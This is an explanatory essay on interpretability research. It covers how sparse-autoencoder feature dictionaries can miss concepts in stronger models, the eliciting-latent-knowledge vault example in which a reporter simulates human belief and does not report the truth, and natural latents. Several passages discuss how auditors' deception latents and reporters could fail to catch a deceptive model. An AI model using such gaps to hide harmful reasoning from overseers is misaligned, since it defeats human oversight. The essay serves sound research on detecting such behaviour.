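# Concepts in stronger AI models that existing interpretability vocabularies lack

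## Feature dictionaries and what they can fail to name

Interpretability researchers try to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, what the network has learned and why it produces the output it does. For language models, much of this work relies on a vocabulary, a long list of patterns that recur in the network's internal activity, each with a short description ("text in French", "a flaw in computer code"). Researchers use the list to describe what the network is doing on new text. For example, an auditor who suspects a model of deceiving its users can look up the entries about deception and see when those patterns are active.

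A feature dictionary's entries come from one network at one point in its development, and their descriptions are in ordinary words. A more capable network might form concepts that the dictionary lacks. An auditor using the old dictionary would see an unexplained gap or, less helpfully, a familiar entry in place of the new concept. Whether this is a serious danger or routine maintenance depends a good deal on how researchers build the dictionaries.

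### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called the *activation*. You can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something the model tracks, such as whether the text is French or mentions a dog. In the simplest picture, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, the activation is a sum of such directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as

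$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly that feature applies to the input. This is a working assumption. Some features may occupy a plane or a curve, and a method that searches only for single directions will describe those badly.

A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may need to represent far more features than that. It can do so by letting the directions overlap, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls *superposition*. This works because most features are absent from most text.

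Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible example, with two features and one number to store them in. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores the first minus the second. A positive number means the first feature is present, a negative number means the second is, and zero means neither is. The code fails only when both features occur together, since 1 − 1 is also zero. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand. Decoding the number requires the rule about signs, because a linear formula applied to the same number recovers only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

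The drawback is that an individual number in the activation no longer represents a single concept, so researchers have to recover the directions to get a readable vocabulary.

### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on a large sample of the first network's activations. Its job is to take each activation apart and put it back together out of a few pieces. In the form that Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use, with the symbols slightly changed, it has two steps:

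$$z = \sigma(W_e\, x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d.$$

The encoder takes the activation $x$, computes one weighted sum of its numbers for each entry in the dictionary, adds a constant, and applies a function $\sigma$ such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result $z$ holds one strength for each entry, or *latent*, and most of the strengths are zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction (a column of $W_d$) by the latent's strength and adds the results to a constant $b_d$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

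Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity, where $S(z)$ is either the sum of the latents' strengths or the number of nonzero latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty makes the SAE reconstruct each activation from a few latents. Otherwise it could spread every activation over the whole dictionary, and no single latent would mean much. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied dictionaries, including one with 131,000 latents, in which fewer than 60 latents were active at a time.

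A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents. Its loss doesn't measure whether a latent is meaningful or how later layers use its direction. A latent may therefore match a feature that the model uses, or it may only help reconstruct activations sparsely.

The usual summary of how well a dictionary rebuilds activations is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

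$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation over the sample. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the dictionary does no better than guessing the mean every time. Shi and colleagues stress what the measure leaves out: a direction that carries a lot of variance can have little effect on the model's behaviour, and a low-variance component can have a large one.

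### How latents get their labels

The latents in a newly trained SAE have no names. Each has a direction and a record of the tokens on which it was active, but dictionaries can contain millions of latents, too many for people to read all the records by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used another language model to read such records for single neurons (individual units of the network). Researchers now use the same procedure for SAE latents.

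Paulo and colleagues label latents in three steps. They first pass ten million tokens of text through the model and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they then show a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens emphasised and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description, called the *label*. In one of their illustrations, the snippets include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the resulting label is about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return. Finally, they test the label by giving it to a language model without the activations and asking the model to predict where the latent is active. They estimate that labelling a million latents this way costs about 200 dollars.

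The test has several versions. In simulation scoring, the original version, the scoring model predicts the latent's activation strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. In detection, the model only judges whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether someone has highlighted the right tokens. A fourth version, purity, measures whether high activations occur only on the concept in the label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) warn that choices such as which text to sample shift all four scores enough to make comparisons between papers doubtful.

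A latent's label depends heavily on which snippets the labelling model gets. Paulo and colleagues note that the strongest examples alone tend to give a crisp label that fits only the strongest activations, while examples from the whole range can give one too broad to be useful. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make the more basic objection that such a label summarises the text that accompanies a latent, so it leaves open what would change in the model's computation if the latent stopped activating. To find that out, researchers have to intervene, for example by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations or removing it and observing how the output changes.

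### A new direction read through an old dictionary

A toy case with three numbers per activation shows how the gap arises. Suppose an older model's dictionary has two latents, with directions

$$a = (1, 0, 0), \qquad b = (0, 1, 0),$$

and suppose their labels are "negotiation" and "weather". Further training turns the older model into a stronger one, which has come to use a new direction

$$c = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8).$$

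(It matters that the stronger model grew out of the older one. Two models trained separately share no common axes, and the old dictionary would then be useless in an obvious way.)

The new concept appears in some text at strength 10, so the activation is $10c = (6, 0, 8)$. The old encoder measures how far the activation extends along $a$ and $b$, and gets 6 and 0. The decoder returns $(6, 0, 0)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0, 0, 8)$. The squared length of the activation is $36 + 64 = 100$, so the dictionary has explained 36% of it. The analyst sees "negotiation, strength 6", which is a familiar label at an unremarkable strength, and the other 64% has no label.

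The large remainder on this activation should raise an alarm, but people usually look at averages. Suppose 99 of every 100 activations are split evenly between $10a$ and $10b$, which the old dictionary reconstructs exactly, and the last is $10c$. The average squared error is then 0.64 and the total variance is about 50.4, so the FVE is 0.987, even though the dictionary misses nearly two thirds of the new concept's squared norm every time it appears.

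If the SAE is retrained on the stronger model with room for a third latent, the new latent could take the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ or $c$ itself. Both reconstruct $10c$ exactly, the first as 6 of $a$ plus 8 of the new latent and the second as 10 of the new latent. The sparsity penalty favours $c$, because it gives a total strength of 10 rather than 14, or one active latent rather than two. The encoder for "negotiation" also has to change. It now computes the first number of the activation minus 0.75 times the third, which on $10c$ gives $6 - 6 = 0$. The false reading disappears, and so does the remainder, apart from a slight shrinkage of the strengths when the penalty is on their sum.

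Training a new or larger dictionary can recover many of the missing concepts, but only if training assigns latents to them. Michaud and colleagues work out what an ideal sparse autoencoder (SAE) would do when each feature is either on or off. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if no latent covers it and $\lambda$ if one does, so a latent for a feature that occurs with probability $p$ reduces the expected loss by $p(1 - \lambda)$. An SAE with $N$ latents therefore does best by covering the $N$ most frequent features. Being new or dangerous gives a rare concept no priority over a common one. An enlarged dictionary may also use its extra latents for narrower versions of features it already had (feature splitting).

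The new latent still needs a label. The labelling model uses snippets on which the latent is active to write a description, perhaps "negotiation between parties who expect to meet again". This description might be exactly right, or it might only be the closest English phrase to a concept that English has no phrase for, in which case the test should give it a mediocre score.

### Missing entries, missing words and concepts beyond human grasp

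These are different failures, and a single remedy will not fix them all.

A *missing entry* is a concept that people already have and could recognise at once, but that has no latent in the SAE in use. A better or larger dictionary fixes this, and building one mostly takes computation.

A *missing word* is a gap in human language, where people could learn a concept but have no name for it yet. Chris Olah, one of the founders of this research field, gives an example in his comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Studying image-recognition models taught him more than he ever needed to know about the features that distinguish dog breeds. A retrained dictionary can include a latent for such a concept, but someone then has to study the examples that activate it and learn what they have in common. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines concepts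 by natural-language descriptions, which is practical but leaves no obvious place for a concept nobody can yet describe.

The remaining possibility is a concept *beyond human grasp*, which people could not learn however well someone taught it. Whether any such concepts exist is disputed. OpenAI allowed for both of the last two cases in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, writing that neurons could represent single concepts that "humans don't understand or have words for".

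A dictionary may fail to name a concept because it has no entry for it, because people have no word for it, or because people cannot grasp it. These cases are hard to tell apart, since each can show up as an unexplained remainder or a poorly scoring label. If a retrained dictionary produces a latent whose label predicts its activity well, the entry was missing. If the label predicts poorly but people learn, with practice, to sort new examples correctly, the word was missing. If people fail to learn, the result is much harder to interpret, because the teaching may have been poor or the latent may mix several features that share no single concept. One failed attempt at teaching therefore doesn't establish that a concept is beyond human grasp.

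In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a summary that Olah endorsed, Evan Hubinger reports Olah's guess that concepts will become clearer and easier to interpret as models improve, up to about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected models to move to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts", which people may have no words for. Asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, he said that he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions human players lack, and that he hoped people could understand them with effort. He pictured concepts that are very useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more effort to master. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, thought the evidence for its optimistic half was thin because it came from image classifiers whose inner workings nobody had pinned down. He added that easily understood concepts can still be hard to recover, since neuroscientists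 struggle to find people's own familiar concepts in the wiring of a brain. On his argument, a feature dictionary could miss many concepts even in a model whose concepts were all human.

### Three conditions for a safety problem

A concept without a label is a loss to science in any case. For it to be a safety problem, three things have to hold together:

1. The stronger model forms concepts that the weaker one lacked.
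2. The interpretability tools, as people actually use them at the time, do not pick those concepts up.
3. The missed concepts matter for dangerous behaviour.

A stronger model might gain its strength largely by combining old concepts faster and more reliably, in which case the old vocabulary would still cover most of what it does. If the model does use new concepts, researchers will miss them if they reuse an old dictionary, rely on average fraction of variance explained (FVE), or accept a plausible label without testing it. They can avoid this by retraining their dictionaries on each new model and examining what the dictionaries leave unexplained as well as the labels.

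Arguments most often skip the third condition, which is about behaviour. A model's new concepts could concern protein chemistry or the endgame in Go and have no bearing on whether it deceives anyone. A deceptive plan might also use only familiar concepts such as hiding, lying and being watched, and auditors would then catch it with the vocabulary they have. The worrying case is a model that reaches a harmful result through a distinction nobody has labelled, or one that divides up the world so differently from its overseers (an ontology mismatch) that their questions about harm do not match anything it represents. FVE cannot show which case holds, because it weights a direction by variance rather than by its effect on behaviour. Evidence has to come from interventions on the part the dictionary misses.

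The speed of capability growth mainly affects the second condition. Rebuilding the tools for a new model means collecting activations, training dictionaries at many layers, labelling them and checking the labels. Shi and colleagues cite an open suite of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, which took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. If capabilities grow gradually, each new model's concepts differ only a little from the last model's, and there is time to rebuild. Hubinger similarly argued in 2019 that tools that work up to about human level, and not far beyond, are still useful if progress is continuous. A sudden jump would leave no time to rebuild, so auditors would have to examine the new model with the old model's dictionary.

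In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years of writing, but thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. More computing power can speed up dictionary training and automated labelling, but it helps much less when a concept has no word, because a person then has to study the examples and learn the concept.

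## The vault and the diamond in eliciting latent knowledge

An auditor who asks a model about deception, or about anything else, relies on the words in the question matching something inside the model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, work through a case where the match can fail even though the question could hardly be plainer: is the diamond still in the room? They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. ("Latent" here means only that the knowledge is hidden. It has nothing to do with the latents of a dictionary.)

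### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The SmartVault is a building that uses sensors and machinery to guard a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does. The AI's main part is a *predictor*, a network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many action sequences through the predictor, people judge the predicted footage, and the vault carries out a sequence whose footage looks good to them.

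Some action sequences produce good footage but lose the diamond. One might let a thief swap the stone for a glass copy, and another might put a picture of the room in front of the camera. The search scores footage, so a safe diamond and a convincing picture of one get the same score. The owner could add more cameras. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this sensible but avoids depending on it, because the owner would end up in a contest with their own security system.

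The predictor seems to contain the missing fact. If a plan covers the camera with a picture, the predictor must represent the picture in some form to forecast the footage correctly. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a *reporter*, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in English. They train it on situations where people can supply confident answers, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when people can no longer tell what happened.

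To see what training might produce, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend on which, and a reasoner uses it to infer the unseen nodes from the seen ones. Real networks are messier, as the paper notes, but a training method that fails in this simple case is hard to trust on real networks.

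A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred into the human's variables. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude.

| Situation | Diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering that people notice | No | No | No |
| Tampering that people cannot notice | No | No | Yes |

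The training data cover only situations in which people can tell what happened. In those situations the two reporters give identical answers and so have the same loss, which means the data cannot determine which one training finds. Any mistakes in the human labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator is penalised for its correct answers.

### Better labels

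*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* evaluates training strategies through a game in which one side proposes a strategy and the other describes a coherent world where it would fail. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the strategy. The standard is this strict because of the concern that a method could work on human-level AI but break soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

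One proposal is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the wrong answer, while the direct translator gets the right one.

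But people can still understand the operator's trick, so a reporter that simulates a very thorough person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses, passes this test perfectly. It fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The natural response is to expand what people know by having AI assistants do science for them. The counterexample is that gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) might find useful knowledge with much less computation than any process that gives people an understanding of it. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining system might take far more computation to train.

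*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then considers a more radical strategy called imitative generalisation. Instead of waiting for scientific progress, this strategy searches over possible changes to the human's own Bayes net for the one that lets the human, with AI help, predict the footage best. In the worst case, the best net has no node for "diamond" or "robber", so the human can predict the footage very well but doesn't know how to answer whether the diamond is still in the vault.

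### When the predictor has no diamond

This is an ontology mismatch, and *ontology identification* is the task of finding how the model's variables correspond to human ones. In the mildest version, the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space. The reporter can then loop over the points to find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. No single variable corresponds to "diamond", but the reporter can still compute it from the variables for all the points.

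"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mentions a translator that tests whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor are equal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would handle this test badly because it computes one weighted sum per latent, and no single weighted sum and threshold can detect that two yes-or-no variables agree. The activations could therefore contain the fact about the diamond without the SAE having any latent that an auditor could label "diamond".

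A stronger model may have a concept that people lack, or people may have a concept that the model never treats as a unit. Christiano and his co-authors offer examples of both, such as an AI that reasons about atoms where people reason about solid objects, or one that forecasts society from principles about the spread of ideas and never represents an individual's beliefs. They consider a neat difference in physics unlikely in practice. Their main worry is a messy mismatch, where the model's computation doesn't divide into anything a person would call an abstraction. They were unsure how much this mattered, and wrote that ontology identification might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

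The problem is older than language models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its own model of the world. For example, an agent that has to keep a room at a set temperature might use a model based on classical physics, which defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

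His remedy is a map $\phi$ from the new model's states to the old model's states, so that the agent can score a new state $s$ by the old goal $U$, as $U(\phi(s))$. He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five positions. He used a computer search to look for the map that best preserved both what the agent sees and the effects of moving left and right. The resulting map matched the two ends exactly and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. With this map, the agent still heads for the right-hand end.

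This works because a programmer wrote both models by hand and the agent can see when it is at an end. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named ontology identification, also used diamonds to explain it. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the AI comes to model the world in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons, someone or something has to identify the carbon in the new model. The vault example raises the same problem for an AI's answers rather than its goals.

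### The mismatch in symbols

Christiano has also stated the problem formally. A person's model of the world is

$$W = (S, P, \Omega, O).$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible histories of the world, $P$ gives their probabilities, $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(s)$ is what a person would observe if history $s$ took place. A function called Answer takes a question and a probability distribution over histories and returns a reply. A person who observes $\omega$ therefore answers question $q$ with

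$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\ P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big).$$

The AI has its own model, $W' = (S', P', \Omega, O')$, with the same possible observations but different histories. The answer we want needs a map $c$ from the AI's histories to the person's:

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\ c(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega))\big).$$

Suppose the question is "Is there milk in the fridge?" and the observation is a minute of footage from a camera inside the fridge, showing a carton on the shelf. The person's histories involve cartons, shelves and people who drink milk, while the AI's might contain only distributions of light, heat and mass.

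Now suppose the camera froze on Tuesday and has sent the same frame ever since. A working camera produces faint speckle that changes from frame to frame, but here it never changes. The person's model treats speckle as noise that carries no information, so it gives nearly all the probability to histories with milk on the shelf, and the answer is yes. The AI's model gives nearly all the probability to histories with a stuck camera. The map $c$ turns these into "the picture is days old, and this household finishes a carton every two days", and the answer is probably not.

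There is a tempting shortcut, which replaces $c$ with

$$c^*(s') = P\big(s \mid O(s) = O'(s')\big).$$

This shortcut takes the AI's history, generates the footage it would produce, and infers what a person would conclude from that footage. It is the human simulator again, and it gives the wrong answer about the milk. The shortcut needs only the person's $P$ and $O$, whereas $c$ has to specify a correspondence between two ways of dividing up the world, and that specification could be very long. If training favours simple solutions, it may well favour the shortcut.

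The 2021 report tries to reverse that preference by penalizing complexity. The penalty may favor a direct translator when the predictor is small, because the translator needs definitions for only a few human concepts, while a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, so if the predictor keeps growing, the translator eventually becomes more complex than the simulator.

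Another proposal penalizes the reporter for reading the predictor's late computations. The predictor works out the footage last, so a human simulator has to wait for it. As a counterexample, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a thief who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond later, but only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it stayed can therefore say yes early. The paper treats computation penalties as more promising than this counterexample suggests, but it offers no version that survives every counterexample.

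Even a perfect $c$ loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's does not, the translation can convey only that Alice is ill. Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem but later doubted it. His tentative view was that, as long as people otherwise keep pace with the AI, events they cannot understand are dangerous only if they have consequences that people do understand, and questions about those consequences can still be answered after translation. If he is right, overseers could tolerate concepts that people cannot understand as long as the reporter was honest about ordinary things like who controls the building.

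### Do capable learners settle on the same concepts?

The main reply is that the mismatch may be rare. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that a short summary of a system usually contains all the information about it that matters far away, and that these summaries are the concepts people use. For example, to predict what a tank of gas will do to the machine around it, you need its temperature, pressure and volume, and can ignore the individual molecules. The hypothesis also holds that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

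If this holds, the vault's predictor very likely has a variable close to "diamond". Wentworth estimated a probability of around 70%, and later 85% or more, that the hypothesis holds and covers the things people care about. In a slide summary, Wentworth claims convergence only for "most" human concepts.

A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the good objection that any phenomenon may have many *useful* abstractions, and alignment becomes much easier only if there is a *unique* one. Competing schools in science are some evidence that there often isn't. Chan, Lang and Jenner's review, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the claim that learners converge from the mathematics meant to describe what they converge on, and criticises the agenda's progress on both its theory and its relevance to alignment.

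The mathematics has since improved. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into another's. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and their models make the same predictions. Each explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$ with a hidden variable, and the two hidden variables may be quite different. Alice's variable, $\Lambda$, is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

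- **Mediation:** once you know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions when the observables are two distant portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion are independent of those in the other.

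The theorem states that Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable also mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it must capture everything they share. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can determine it from either observable, so it is part of what they share and Bob's variable must determine it. For the converse, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's guarantee holds only if each observable determines her variable.

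The theorem is less reassuring about the vault than it seems. Let Alice be the owner and Bob the predictor, and let the observables be the camera and a scale under the pedestal. Suppose that one time in a thousand someone steals the diamond and rigs both instruments to show that it is there. Otherwise the instruments are accurate, and the diamond is present half the time. The owner starts with one bit of uncertainty about the diamond, and reading either instrument reduces it to about 0.01 bits. "The diamond is present" is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and the approximate version of the theorem guarantees that the predictor's variables almost determine it. But the guarantee is an average, like the fraction of variance explained, and all the error can fall on the one case in a thousand that matters. The variable "the instruments show a diamond" meets both conditions exactly, because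 the instruments always agree, so the theorem's guarantee is exact for the appearance of a diamond and only approximate for its presence.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the observables, though they can disagree about other things. A stronger AI will often predict better than its owner. Natural latents also don't always exist. When the theorem does apply, it proves that a translation exists but doesn't show how complicated it is or how to find it. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" had already assumed that a translation exists, and the difficulty it described was getting training to select it.

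The theorem also applies to the new concepts of stronger models if we swap the roles of people and models. If a model's concept is a natural latent over things that people predict as well as the model does, the concept must be a function of what people already track. People seem to lack a word for such a concept rather than the ability to grasp it, although the function could still be too complicated for anyone to learn. The theorem doesn't cover concepts that people would need better predictions to use.

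### Can training find the translation automatically?

One response to the 2021 report argues that a fully automatic solution would imply an implausibly strong result. It requires a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no, and that correctly answers yes in at least one case beyond those people can label. Developers could then add the newly solved cases to the training data, train a new predictor and reporter, and repeat. Each round is safe, so the combined system is safe, and if every round can make progress, the process stops only when it has answered every case.

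"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this implausible because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, the dog would look healthy but starve, because its mirrored body could not digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be fine. The paper argues that no set of plain factual answers could teach a reporter which changes are harmless, but acknowledges that it did not find a formal contradiction.

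The argument seems to me to put too much weight on the repetition. Hmm.

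## Larger dictionaries and larger models

The vault argument concerns concepts that a predictor might have, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers look at the concepts of a model that exists. The simplest experiment is to keep the model fixed and train larger and larger dictionaries on it. The extra latents might stand for concepts that the smaller dictionary lacked, in which case auditors should expect gaps in any dictionary they can train. Or they might only divide old concepts more finely, in which case the smaller dictionary covered the same concepts in less detail. Both happen, and it is often hard to tell which is true of a given latent.

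A larger dictionary can reveal only what the model under study already represents. Finding out whether stronger models form concepts that weaker ones lack requires comparing models, or one model at different stages of training, and fewer experiments do that.

### From 512 latents to 34 million

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to more than 131,000 latents on a small language model whose single layer has 512 neurons. As the dictionaries grow, a latent tends to split into several narrower ones (feature splitting). One small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a scheme that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits, while a larger one had three. One of the three was active mostly on the letters and another mostly on the digits. The researchers could not make sense of the third until they decoded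 the strings and found that it was active where the base64 contained ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction in the model, although it is easy to understand once pointed out.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model. All three averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance.

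| Latents | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

A *dead* latent is one that was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones, so much of the extra computation was wasted. Some latents counted as dead may represent rare concepts, though. A latent for something that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never being active in the sample.

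The San Francisco column shows a typical case of splitting. The eleven latents in the largest dictionary all point in similar directions and cover narrower parts of what one latent covered before. But nearby in the same space of directions, Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries. In the smallest dictionary, even the nearest latents had no connection with earthquakes. All three dictionaries were trained on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, so the smallest one was missing a concept the model already had.

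Even the largest dictionary had many such gaps. To test for a concept, the researchers gave the model a prompt ending in the concept's name, took the five most active latents, had a language model describe each one, and asked a person whether any of the descriptions picked out the concept. They found latents for about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

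### How common a concept has to be

Frequency mostly decided which concepts got a latent. Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurs in text like the SAE's training data. In every category, a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at about the same frequency, slightly below

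$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{A},$$

where $A$ is the number of live latents. The counts are rough, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal, but the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide once they are rescaled by $A$.

This is roughly what to expect if an SAE with $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent features, as Michaud and colleagues' ideal SAE does. Words and similar items often follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as common as the first. If features do too, the rarest feature with a latent would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

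An advanced concept, such as a protein design trick that only specialists use, might come up once in a billion tokens of general text, or about once in 10,000 books. The largest Claude dictionary has 12 million live latents, and a concept must appear about once in 12 million tokens to get its own latent there, so the trick is about 80 times too rare. An SAE would need on the order of a billion live latents to have one for it.

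The computation needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues suggest, as an assumption, that each concept must appear in the training data a certain number of times before the SAE learns it. If so, the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the number of latents, and the computation grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take roughly 7,000 times the computation.

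A researcher can choose the text used to train the dictionary. In a collection of protein-design papers, the trick might come up once in 100,000 tokens, and a modest dictionary trained on those papers could have a latent for it. (This assumes that the SAE's training text is what counts. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from the effect of the model's training text, because the two were nearly the same mixture.) But the researcher has to guess where the concept occurs. That is easy for a concept people already have, but nobody knows which papers to collect for a concept that only the model has.

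Even if a concept has no latent of its own, a combination of other latents may still represent it in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Readers can easily recognise a familiar place from two labels, but they could mistake a new idea described by two old labels for two separate old ideas.

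### GPT-4 rebuilt from 16 million latents

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens. Their SAE uses a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, in place of a sparsity penalty. With some other training changes, only about 7% of the latents were dead. This suggests that 65% of latents were dead in the largest Claude dictionary mostly because of how it was trained.

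Running GPT-4 with the dictionary's reconstructions in place of its real activations worsened its predictions to about the level of a model with a tenth of its training compute. A tenfold difference in compute is large, so much of what separates a stronger model from a weaker one could be in the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. But small errors spread over every token can also raise the loss by the same amount without removing any particular concept.

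Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. At a fixed $k$, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and each additional latent reduced the error by less. This could happen because larger models have more concepts, or because they have the same concepts but longer activation vectors, with more numbers to reconstruct per token. The researchers counted latents without examining what they represent.

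### Why a new latent need not be a new concept

A latent that is new to a dictionary can represent a concept people already know. Splitting is the most obvious way this happens, but not the only one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word. A latent for "starts with S" was active on most such words but inactive on a few, such as "short", that had their own latents. They called this *feature absorption*.

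This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On "short" the activation contains $g + s$. The SAE can rebuild this exactly with two latents at strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with one latent along $g + s$ at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The single latent is penalized less under either form of the penalty, as $c$ was in the negotiation example.

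The resulting latent has a direction that no smaller dictionary contained, but smaller dictionaries already covered everything it represents. For an auditor, the worse consequence is that the general latent may stop activating on the cases the new latent covers. If a larger dictionary has a latent for falsified invoices, for example, its deception latent may be inactive on texts about them. A search using the deception latent would miss those texts, even though the dictionary as a whole is more detailed.

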